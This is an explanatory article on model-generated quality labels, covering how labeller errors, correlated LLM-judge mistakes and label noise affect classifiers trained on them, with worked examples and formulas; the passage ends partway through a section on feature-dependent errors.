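# Model-generated quality labels: how their errors reach the classifiers trained on them, and what can be done

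## What are model-generated quality labels?

A quality label is a class or number that records how good an example is by some standard, such as whether an answer is correct or how useful a web page would be for teaching. A model-generated label is one that a model, rather than a person, assigns. Developers rely on these labels because modern training sets are far too large for people to judge item by item. People label a small sample, a model applies their standard to the rest, and a second model trains on the resulting labels. The first model makes mistakes, and the second has no direct way to detect them.

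The *labeller* is the model that assigns labels or scores to the large dataset, and the *student* is the later model trained on those labels or scores. The *seed set* is the small human-labelled sample used to build the labeller. Careful developers also keep a *trusted set* of human-labelled examples, which they leave out of the labeller's training and use to check or correct the labeller. A *weak label* is any cheap, imperfect label from a model, a hand-written rule or another indirect source. A *pseudo-label* is a weak label predicted by a model.

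### The pipeline

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one task, finding educational web pages in 35 European languages. Fifteen people rated 511 English documents from 0 to 5, with three ratings per document. They had a training session first, because some raters in a pilot had misunderstood the task despite written guidelines. The team translated the documents into all 35 languages, had a range of language models rate them, and picked three models from different families whose rankings agreed well with the people's. Those three then rated up to 500,000 web documents per language, about 14 million in all. The team trained small regression models on a sample of 500,000 documents to reproduce these ratings. The regression models run on top of an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They are fast enough to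 rate a whole web crawl, producing about 11,000 annotations a minute on one graphics processor.

This pipeline uses the human ratings to choose the language model and the wording of its prompt, not to train the model. A prompted language model can already rate educational value to some extent. The human ratings still affect which labels it produces, so the term "seed set" covers this case too.

Seed sets vary widely in size. *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a model that outlines objects in images, and fine-tunes two "AI verifiers" on around ten million human judgements. One verifier judges whether an outline is good enough, and the other judges whether any object still lacks one. Together they more than doubled the rate at which the project produced training data. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) chose its labelling model and prompt using only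 100 texts. People had rated 50 of them. The other 50 were translations from English that kept the scores a classifier model had given the originals.

Small classifiers often label most of the documents because having a language model label them all is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which describes a corpus restricted to primary-school knowledge, estimates that it would cost about $46 million to have a language model label all of FineWeb-Edu, a large public set of educational web pages. Its developers instead had a language model label a subset and trained classifiers on those labels. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a strong language model judges documents using a handwritten prompt and a small in-house classifier is trained on its judgements. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first language model for phones, also divides the work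 this way. Errors can enter when the small classifier learns from the language model's labels, and again when it selects documents for another model to train on.

### Targets, filters and rewards

The most direct use of a quality label is as a training target, which the student learns to predict. Hallucination detectors, for example, are classifiers that flag answers a source document does not support. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the common practice of training them on a language model's judgements of the answers. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied a case with no human labels, although the labels were not strictly quality judgements. Their student routes messages, for instance to the right support department. A language model wrote its 2,818 training rows and their answers, and a row was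 kept only if a second, blind pass picked the same answer. "Every label is a model opinion," they write. The screening cannot remove an error that both passes share.

Labels can also be used as filters, where the label determines whether an example enters the training set and the student may never see the label itself. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). A small regression model learned from 410,000 of those scores and then rated the full corpus of 15 trillion tokens (word pieces). Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. This method is called classifier-based quality filtering. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that it was also used for the datasets DCLM and Nemotron-CC and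 the language models Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, a combined measure of how many of the good pages it found and how many of the pages it picked were good. The developers computed this score on the remaining 50,000 pages, treating Llama's scores as correct. It therefore measures agreement with Llama and is weak evidence of agreement with people. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave people and a later Llama model the same instructions for scoring 100 pages, chosen because the classifier's scores for them were unstable. The people scored the pages 0.77 points lower on average than the model did.

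Image datasets are filtered in the same way. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was trained on people's ratings of images and then used to score LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.2 billion English-captioned images passed a threshold of 4.5, while only about 625,000 passed 6.5. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were pre-trained on the resulting dataset. The predictor's training ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, so the preferences of a fairly narrow group shaped the selection of over a billion images.

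The remaining use of quality labels is to provide rewards. A reward model scores each answer a language model produces, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built such reward models using labels that record which of two answers is better. People verified the "gold" labels, and language models that saw similar gold examples in their prompts then produced "silver" labels for further pairs. This first stage yielded roughly a million pairs. A second stage involved no people, and the finished reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. Training against a reward pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, even when the score is undeserved.

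### Where the practice comes from

The earliest precursor of model-generated labels is self-training. From the 1960s on, researchers trained a classifier on a few labelled examples, used it to label more, and trained again on the enlarged set, generally adding only the labels in which the classifier was most confident. A well-known instance is David Yarowsky's 1995 method for telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Other researchers studied wrong labels over the same period. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error pattern together, work that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, call seminal. In 1988 Angluin and Laird analysed learning from examples whose two-valued labels flip with a fixed probability; at a probability of one half, the labels carry no information. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues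 extended guarantees for learning from flipped labels to cases where the probability of a flip depends on the class. Later systems replaced human annotators with short programmed rules that each vote on an example or abstain, and *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation* (2026) traces the models that combine those votes back to Dawid and Skene. Language models were then used to produce the labels. Classifiers trained on synthetic annotations had already filtered the unpublished training data of Llama 3 and Phi-3 when FineWeb-Edu made the method public in 2024.

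### Describing the labels and their errors

A *hard label* names one class, while a *soft label* gives a probability for each class, such as 60% good and 40% bad. Converting soft labels to hard ones discards the labeller's uncertainty, and rounding scores has a similar effect. The FineWeb-Edu classifier produces a continuous score, which the developers rounded to a whole number before applying the threshold. This keeps a page that scores 2.6 and removes one that scores 2.4, although the two scores are close.

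The *noise rate* is the share of labels that are wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites studies that put it at roughly 5% in real-world datasets, while Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, give a range of 8.0% to 38.5%. The gap presumably comes partly from differences in the datasets examined. Calling a label wrong also requires a true label to compare it with, and human labels contain errors too. Chew and colleagues attribute those errors to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, and passing lapses such as fatigue. They also allow that, for some tasks, annotators may hold different but equally valid truths. Even after training, the raters in the study by Ali and colleagues reached a majority verdict on only 78.5% of documents.

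A single rate hides which mistakes the labeller makes. The *transition matrix* sets them out. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an example whose true class is $i$ receives the label $j$:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i),$$

where $y$ is the true class and $\tilde{y}$ the observed label. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English-French language models, contains counts from which one row follows. Of 2,493 documents with the reference label "high" quality, the project's classifier called 1,930 high, 531 medium and 32 low, which gives a row of about 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01. The reference labels were synthetic too, so the row describes how the classifier departs from its own training labels, and the matrix against human judgement could look different.

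Theorists distinguish kinds of noise by what the probability of an error depends on:

- In *symmetric noise* every class has the same noise rate $\tau$, and errors spread evenly over the other classes. With $c$ classes the diagonal entries are $1-\tau$ and all others are $\tau/(c-1)$.
- *Class-conditional noise* lets the probability of each error depend on the true class, and on nothing else. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which a labeller is likelier to call a cat than a fish. Symmetric noise is the special case in which no confusion is likelier than another.
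- *Instance-dependent noise* lets the probability depend on the features of the example as well. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) mentions annotators who take a truck for a car because the image is blurred. If sharp photographs of trucks cause no trouble, then the error depends on the photograph, and one row of probabilities for "truck" cannot describe it.

Experimenters often use the simpler kinds of noise because they are easy to create. Khan and Misri, for instance, made symmetric noise by replacing some correct answers with random wrong ones, and class-conditional noise by replacing them with the option that well-trained models most often confuse with the right one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats instance-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors. That is surely right when the labeller is a model,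 since its output depends only on the features (apart from any randomness in sampling the answer). Errors are *systematic* when they recur in the same direction on the same kind of example.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 documents, 5% are good, and a labeller accepts 90% of the good documents and rejects 95% of the bad ones. Both of the labeller's rates would look respectable in a report.

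| | Marked good | Marked bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Truly bad | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| All | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

The labeller marks 92,500 documents as good, but 47,500 of them, or 51%, are bad. Bad documents outnumber good ones nineteen to one, so mislabelling 5% of the bad ones adds more documents to this set than correctly labelling 90% of the good ones. The overall noise rate is only 5.25%, about what researchers find in ordinary datasets. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a useless labeller that marked every document bad would be right 95% of the time, slightly more often than this one.

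The transition matrix alone does not give this result. Each row gives the chance of each label for documents of one true class, but someone who trains on the selected documents needs the chance that a document marked good is good. That chance also depends on how common good documents are. If half of the million were good, the same labeller with the same matrix would mark 475,000 documents as good and be wrong about 25,000 of them, around 5%. The documents a labeller selects from the open web can therefore include a much larger share of errors than those it selects from a balanced test sample.

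Developers would have to estimate the two rates in the example from human labels, and a seed set gives imprecise estimates. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains about 50 good ones. The standard error of a 90% catch rate estimated on 50 documents is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$, or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 good documents, which means labelling about 18,000 random ones. The calculation also assumes that the labeller was not trained on the documents used to test it. If developers train it on 800 of the 1,000 documents and test it on the other 200, the test set contains about ten good documents, and the standard error rises to more than 9 points.

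The estimate for bad documents matters more in this example, even though it is much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.7 points from 950 cases. A range of two standard errors either way would put the share of bad documents that get selected between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and the share of the selection that is bad between 43% and 57%.

*RSReasoner* (2026), on a dataset of questions that pick out a target in geospatial images, has the same scarcity with the classes reversed. People labelled 503 questions to help choose the model that would check the full dataset, but only 47 were invalid, the kind the model had to catch. People later inspected 6,523 of the questions that had passed the model's check and accepted 95.48%. This inspection estimates the error rate among the kept questions to about a quarter of a percentage point, but it does not measure how many valid questions the model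 rejected.

Developers can also choose seed documents so that every quality level is represented. Ali and colleagues started with about 450,000 pages that a language model had already scored and selected 100 for each score from 0 to 4. They found only 11 pages with the top score.

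## Why do a labelling model's errors not cancel out?

Suppose a labeller scores web pages for educational value, and each score is the page's true value plus an error. If the errors were independent, random and zero on average, scores that were too high would offset scores that were too low, and a classifier trained on enough pages would learn roughly the right values. But if the labeller also overrates every page with formulas by half a point, that part of the error does not cancel. If the random part has a standard deviation of one point, the average error over 100 such pages is 0.5, give or take 0.1. Over 10,000 pages it is 0.5, give or take 0.01, so more data reduces the random variation but not the half-point bias.

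*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for this, for people or language models that estimate how a given group would judge an item. Slightly simplified, it reads

$$\hat{f}(x) = f^*(x) + b_{\text{repr}}(x) + b_{\text{proc}}(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the true value for item $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. The two $b$ terms are biases. For a language model, $b_{\text{repr}}$ depends on what its original training text covered, and $b_{\text{proc}}$ on how later training and the prompt shape its answers. A model that answers without random sampling gives the same text the same label each time, so $\varepsilon$ is close to zero and asking again gains nothing. Its errors can still offset one another if they vary haphazardly among pages that look alike to the student. They do not if they follow a feature that the student can also detect.

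### Where the patterns come from

If the seed set leaves out some kinds of example, the labeller has no standard to copy for them. Suppose people label encyclopaedia articles and forum posts, and the labeller then has to score lecture transcripts by whatever they have in common with those pages. Transcribed speech looks more like a forum post than an encyclopaedia article, so good lectures will tend to score too low. Hand-written rules fail in the same way. A Stanford DAWN blog post, *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0*, describes address-recognition rules that suit one country's format and perform very poorly on addresses from elsewhere. Such a failure barely changes overall accuracy if few of the test examples come from other countries. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren,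 2026) therefore advises researchers to stratify the human-labelled test set by any subgroups they plan to analyse, such as time periods or data sources.

The people who label the seed set also have consistent biases. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator without medical knowledge marks as false the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of bone fractures, and does so again on a second attempt. Adding annotators helps only if they don't share the same bias. Stanford DAWN points out that music listeners from one region probably have similar ideas of genre, so treating their labels as independent double-counts the region's bias. A labelling model trained on a narrow group's labels then applies that group's taste to the whole dataset, as the LAION aesthetics predictor did with the taste of photographers and AI enthusiasts.

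A vague rubric leaves some cases for the labeller to decide. Fang and colleagues reproduce a fairly tight rubric for rating how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal that names the tutorial and the five assigned articles scores 2. Four expert annotators reached an agreement above 0.85 with this rubric. With a looser one, people would disagree more, and the disagreement would be visible in their labels. But a single model may decide the unclear cases the same way every time, so its labels look consistent even where the rubric doesn't justify them.

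Surface features can mislead a labeller even when every seed label is correct. In a hypothetical seed set with equal numbers of good and bad pages, 90% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones have section headings. A labeller that relied only on headings would match the human labels 90% of the time. If half of the bad pages on the open web also have headings, this labeller would pass every one of them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raise the possibility of this kind of error when they ask whether the FineWeb-Edu classifier detects educational content or Wikipedia's style.

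Language models also have biases that do not come from a seed set. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models favour long answers and options listed early. The preference for length probably comes from training on human feedback, which often rewards longer responses. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of social-desirability bias, examines whether models apply the label "harmful" too often or too rarely. The direction matters when estimating how common hate speech is, because errors in both directions partly offset each other in the total, while errors in one direction add up.

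### Splitting the errors by type and source

Xu and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 made on four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating the grammar of sentences written by second-language learners. They classed a label one step from the correct one as *boundary ambiguity*, and a label two or more steps away as *conceptual misidentification*. They then divided each type into errors that come from ambiguity in the task and errors specific to the model.

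Two graduate students in education labelled a small sample from each task, using the instructions the models received, so that the team could estimate how much of the models' error came from the task. If people make a given type of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the team attributes a share $h/(h+m)$ of the model's errors to the task. The task-driven error rate is then $hm/(h+m)$, and the rest of $m$ is specific to the model. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 cut the model-specific errors, while the task-driven errors changed by less than 1% on every task. Better prompts had a similar effect. The team concludes that improving the model or the prompt does little to reduce task-driven errors.

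That may well be true, but the formula produces much of the pattern by itself. If people err on 10% of items and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the task-driven part falls only from 8% to 7.5%, whatever caused the improvement. The method also does not check whether people and the model err on the same items, which would be more direct evidence of an ambiguous task. The split into types is more reliable because it needs only the labels and the correct answers. It shows whether a labeller mostly confuses neighbouring scores or makes larger mistakes.

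Studies differ in what they mean by "systematic" errors. Xu and colleagues use the word for errors that come from ambiguity in the task and call model-specific errors "random", so a model's steady preference for long answers counts as random. Fang and colleagues call any consistent, predictable deviation systematic, which includes that preference. Consistent deviation prevents errors from cancelling. An ambiguous task leads to it only when the labeller settles unclear cases in a consistent direction.

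### Can several labellers outvote the errors?

An obvious remedy is to have several models label each example and take the majority label. Take three labellers that each choose between two classes, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

This is the logic of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. But if the three labellers always err on the same examples, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single labeller, at 80%.

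Some developers keep only the examples on which every labeller agrees. If three labellers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of examples and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so 98.5% of the labels kept are correct. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every example, so the filter removes nothing and 20% of the labels are still wrong.

Majority voting also gives a poor labeller the same weight as a good one. The method of Dawid and Skene deals with this by estimating a transition matrix for each labeller without any true labels. It starts from a guess at the truth, usually the majority vote, and compares each labeller with that guess to estimate the labeller's matrix. It then uses the matrices to recompute the probability of each class for each example, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If labeller $k$ gives an example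 the label $\ell_k$, the probability that its true class is $c$ is

$$P(y = c \mid \ell_1, \dots, \ell_K) \propto \pi_c \prod_{k=1}^{K} T^{(k)}_{c,\,\ell_k},$$

where $\pi_c$ is the overall share of class $c$ and $T^{(k)}$ is the labeller's transition matrix. Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to short programs called labelling functions. Its example task is to decide whether a sentence in a scientific paper says that a gene causes a disease. One function looks the pair up in a database, and another applies a rough rule to many more sentences. A *label model* then finds the accuracies and voting rates that make the functions' observed votes most probable, and converts the votes into soft labels for a student. Under the paper's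 assumptions, a fixed number of functions is enough for the student's error to fall as fast with more unlabelled data as it would with more hand-labelled data. Snorkel is a widely used system of this kind.

The basic version of data programming makes the same independence assumption as Dawid–Skene. Ratner and colleagues found that users often write functions with clear dependencies, so their method lets users declare these, for instance by stating that two functions are similar or that one corrects another's mistakes. This works only if users know about the dependencies. *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) reports that popular software libraries commonly assume there are none.

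### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The effect of the independence assumption is easiest to see in a method by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, which needs no repeated guessing. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and let $a_i$ be the average product of labeller $i$'s label and the truth. The product is +1 when the label is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a labeller with 80% accuracy has $a_i = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. This number measures the labeller's correlation with the truth, and nobody can observe it without true labels. Anyone can observe $E_{ij}$, however, the average product of the labels from labellers $i$ and $j$. Because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1, independent errors imply

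$$E_{ij} = a_i a_j.$$

Three labellers give three such equations, and solving them for the first labeller yields

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}.$$

The square root gives only the size of $a_1$. Choosing the positive sign requires the further assumption that the labellers are, on average, better than chance.

If three independent labellers are each 80% accurate, any two of them agree on 68% of examples and disagree on 32%, so each $E_{ij}$ is 0.36. The formula gives $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.36/0.36} = 0.6$, which converts to the correct accuracy of 80%. If the three labellers are identical, they never disagree, so each $E_{ij}$ is 1 and the formula gives 1. All three then appear to be perfect, although a fifth of their labels are wrong.

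| Three labellers, each 80% accurate | $E_{12}$ | $E_{13}$ | $E_{23}$ | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 and 2 identical, 3 independent | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 100%, 100%, 68% |

The last row is arguably the worst, because the third labeller gets the lowest estimate even though it is as accurate as the others and is the only one that adds information. A vote weighted by these estimates would ignore it.

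Rühling Cachay and colleagues produced an extreme version of this failure. They combined one labeller that gave the true labels with between two and 2,000 copies of another that voted by coin flip. Snorkel and the three-labeller method both fell to chance level. The team's own system, which also uses the features of each example, performed as well as a student trained on the true labels. Coin flips are a fairly easy case for such a system, because nothing in the examples predicts them. A labelling model's errors do depend on the example, so features may be less useful for detecting them. However, the system also withstood ten copies of a labeller designed to mislead.

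No method can tell from agreement alone whether labellers are right. *Integrated Weak Learning* (Hayes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that different combinations of true labels and transition matrices can produce the same weak labels. If three labellers always agree, their votes look the same whether they are all right or share every error. In the paper's experiments, a fairly small number of trusted labels was enough to train a useful student model.

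Statisticians can also model the dependence between labellers instead of assuming that they err independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of labellers that measures how strongly their votes move together. They prove that a method which assumes independence can keep mislabelling a constant fraction of items however many labellers vote, even if each labeller is better than chance. In their construction, the labellers sometimes mostly vote for the wrong answer together, and the method treats the near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence. Their own method beat the standard ones on three real tasks with six language models.

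### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

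Comparing models' agreement with random picking is a weak test, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how often other models converge on the same wrong answer to each question. Some excess agreement remained across 38 models and ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most. This correction is too lenient for judging a majority vote, because a plausible wrong option still wins if most models choose it.

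Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on voting directly. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people each had also labelled. With $k$ labellers whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

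The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the models found a contradiction where there was none. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the plain majority vote.

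Some of the models' "errors" could be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of these sentence pairs. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same nine models were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with a fixed verdict on which is better. Asking the models to reason step by step about the sentence pairs raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

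More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be about 98% accurate, but the vote among these three was 93.3% accurate.

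Models' errors overlap on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and models, therefore assigns probabilities to two explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and updates them as more judgements arrive.

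Using models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Combining different kinds of model seems to help more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) took the documents that at least one of two models misclassified and measured the share that both misclassified. This share averaged 0.52 between large language models in one task. When one of the two models was RoBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model, it was 0.24 in one task and 0.27 in another.

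Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less correlated, but it can also make the majority vote less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. On RewardBench, a panel of six leading and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%), presumably because the open models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models were not much more accurate than the open ones, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

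## How much do wrong labels harm a classifier trained on them?

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they harm a classifier. A two-class classifier can tolerate a large share if the errors are spread evenly across both classes, but a smaller share can do lasting damage if the errors are concentrated in one class or one kind of example.

### How errors move the student's cut-off

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an example with features $x$ is truly positive, for instance that a web page is good. It can lie between 0 and 1 because pages that look alike to the student may differ in quality. With true labels, the most accurate rule is to predict "good" whenever $\eta(x)$ exceeds 1/2. Now suppose the labeller marks a share $\rho_+$ of the good pages as bad and a share $\rho_-$ of the bad pages as good, and that these shares are the same for every kind of page (class-conditional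 noise). A page can get the label "good" either because it is good and the labeller was right, or because it is bad and the labeller was wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-\,(1-\eta(x)) = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-.$$

A flexible student with enough data learns $\tilde\eta$, since it never sees the true labels. It predicts "good" when $\tilde\eta(x)$ exceeds 1/2, which happens when

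$$\eta(x) > \frac{1/2-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived this cut-off in 2013, on the condition that the two error rates add up to less than 1. If both rates equal $\rho$, the fraction becomes $(1/2-\rho)/(1-2\rho) = 1/2$. Symmetric noise below 50% therefore leaves the ideal decision unchanged. Unequal rates move it, sometimes a long way:

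| Good pages mislabelled ($\rho_+$) | Bad pages mislabelled ($\rho_-$) | Noise rate if half of the pages are good | Student predicts "good" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 82% |
| 5% | 40% | 22.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | never |
| 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 53% |

The first three rows have the same noise rate. In the second row, the student rejects every page with a 50% to 82% chance of being good. In the fourth row, the labeller misses half of the good pages and makes no other mistakes, and the student never predicts "good".

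The last row uses the error rates of the labeller in the earlier worked example. About half of the documents that labeller selected were bad, but the cut-off of a student trained on all of its labels would move by only three points if the errors depended only on the class.

The effect of a shifted cut-off depends on how many examples lie between the old cut-off and the new one. If the features make it obvious which pages are good, $\eta(x)$ is always near 0 or 1 and few predictions change. The student's ranking also stays the same, because $\tilde\eta$ rises whenever $\eta$ does. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the ranking also stays the same under a broader kind of noise, in which errors are most common where the true class is most uncertain.

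Symmetric noise does change the scores. At a noise rate of 20%, $\tilde\eta$ can only range from 20% to 80%, so a filter that kept pages scoring at least 90% would keep nothing. The guarantee for symmetric noise holds at a cut-off of one half, but Menon and colleagues show that it fails at every other cut-off.

With more than two classes, symmetric noise is harmless in the ideal case until the true class stops being the most common label. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts this threshold at $(c-1)/c$ for $c$ classes, or 90% wrong labels for ten classes. When all the errors in a class go to the same wrong class, the threshold can be as low as 50%.

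### What random errors cost when data is limited

These results assume unlimited data. With a finite dataset, even symmetric noise costs accuracy, because it makes the correct decision harder to detect. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure this effect with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

$$\kappa(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-1/2}{\eta(x)-1/2},\; 0\right\},$$

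which compares how far the noisy and the true probabilities are from an even split. Symmetric noise gives $\kappa = 1-2\rho$ everywhere. In their bounds, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$ with $n$ labels, so offsetting the noise takes about $1/\kappa^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a noise rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

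Khan and Misri measured the cost for their message-routing student, which reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on all 2,818 unaltered rows. They then replaced some of the labels:

| Labels replaced | Kind of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | The option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

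The first change is too small to distinguish from chance, and each figure comes from a single run. With 40% random errors, or about 1,700 correct labels and 1,100 wrong ones, the student scored about 78%. That is slightly less than the 79.8% it averaged in the learning-curve runs with only 564 unaltered rows. The student also became underconfident in every noisy run, as expected if the noise compresses its scores.

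Errors that favoured the most confusable option harmed the classifier more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. One reason may be that they can change which label is most likely when two classes are close. Suppose a message belongs to class A with probability 55% and to class B with probability 45%, and the labeller turns 20% of A into B and 20% of B into C. The label is then A 44% of the time and B 47% of the time, so the classifier learns the wrong answer. Khan and Misri note that they cannot separate this effect from that of concentrating errors on one option, because they did not test sending each class's errors to a fixed class chosen at random.

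They also estimated how noisy their original labels were. A second model, from another family, disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, choosing the most confusable option in about half of those cases. Errors at that rate in the training data would lower the classifier's score by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. The 3.5% estimate would be too low if the two models make some of the same mistakes, as language models often do.

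The same noise rate can do far more damage on other datasets. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) tested classifiers on product categories from the online shop Flipkart. Replacing 20% of the training labels cut the macro-F1 of ModernBERT, a small text classifier, from 80.0 to 60.0, and that of RoBERTa from 81.7 to 61.0. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, counting rare and common classes equally.) These classifiers probably had few examples per category, since training them on a tenth of the data gave scores of only 23.2 and 31.8. When a category has only a handful of examples, a few wrong labels can easily outnumber the right ones.

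### Errors that follow the features

A labelling model's error rate varies with the features of the example, so $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ become functions of $x$:

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+(x))\,\eta(x) + \rho_-(x)\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

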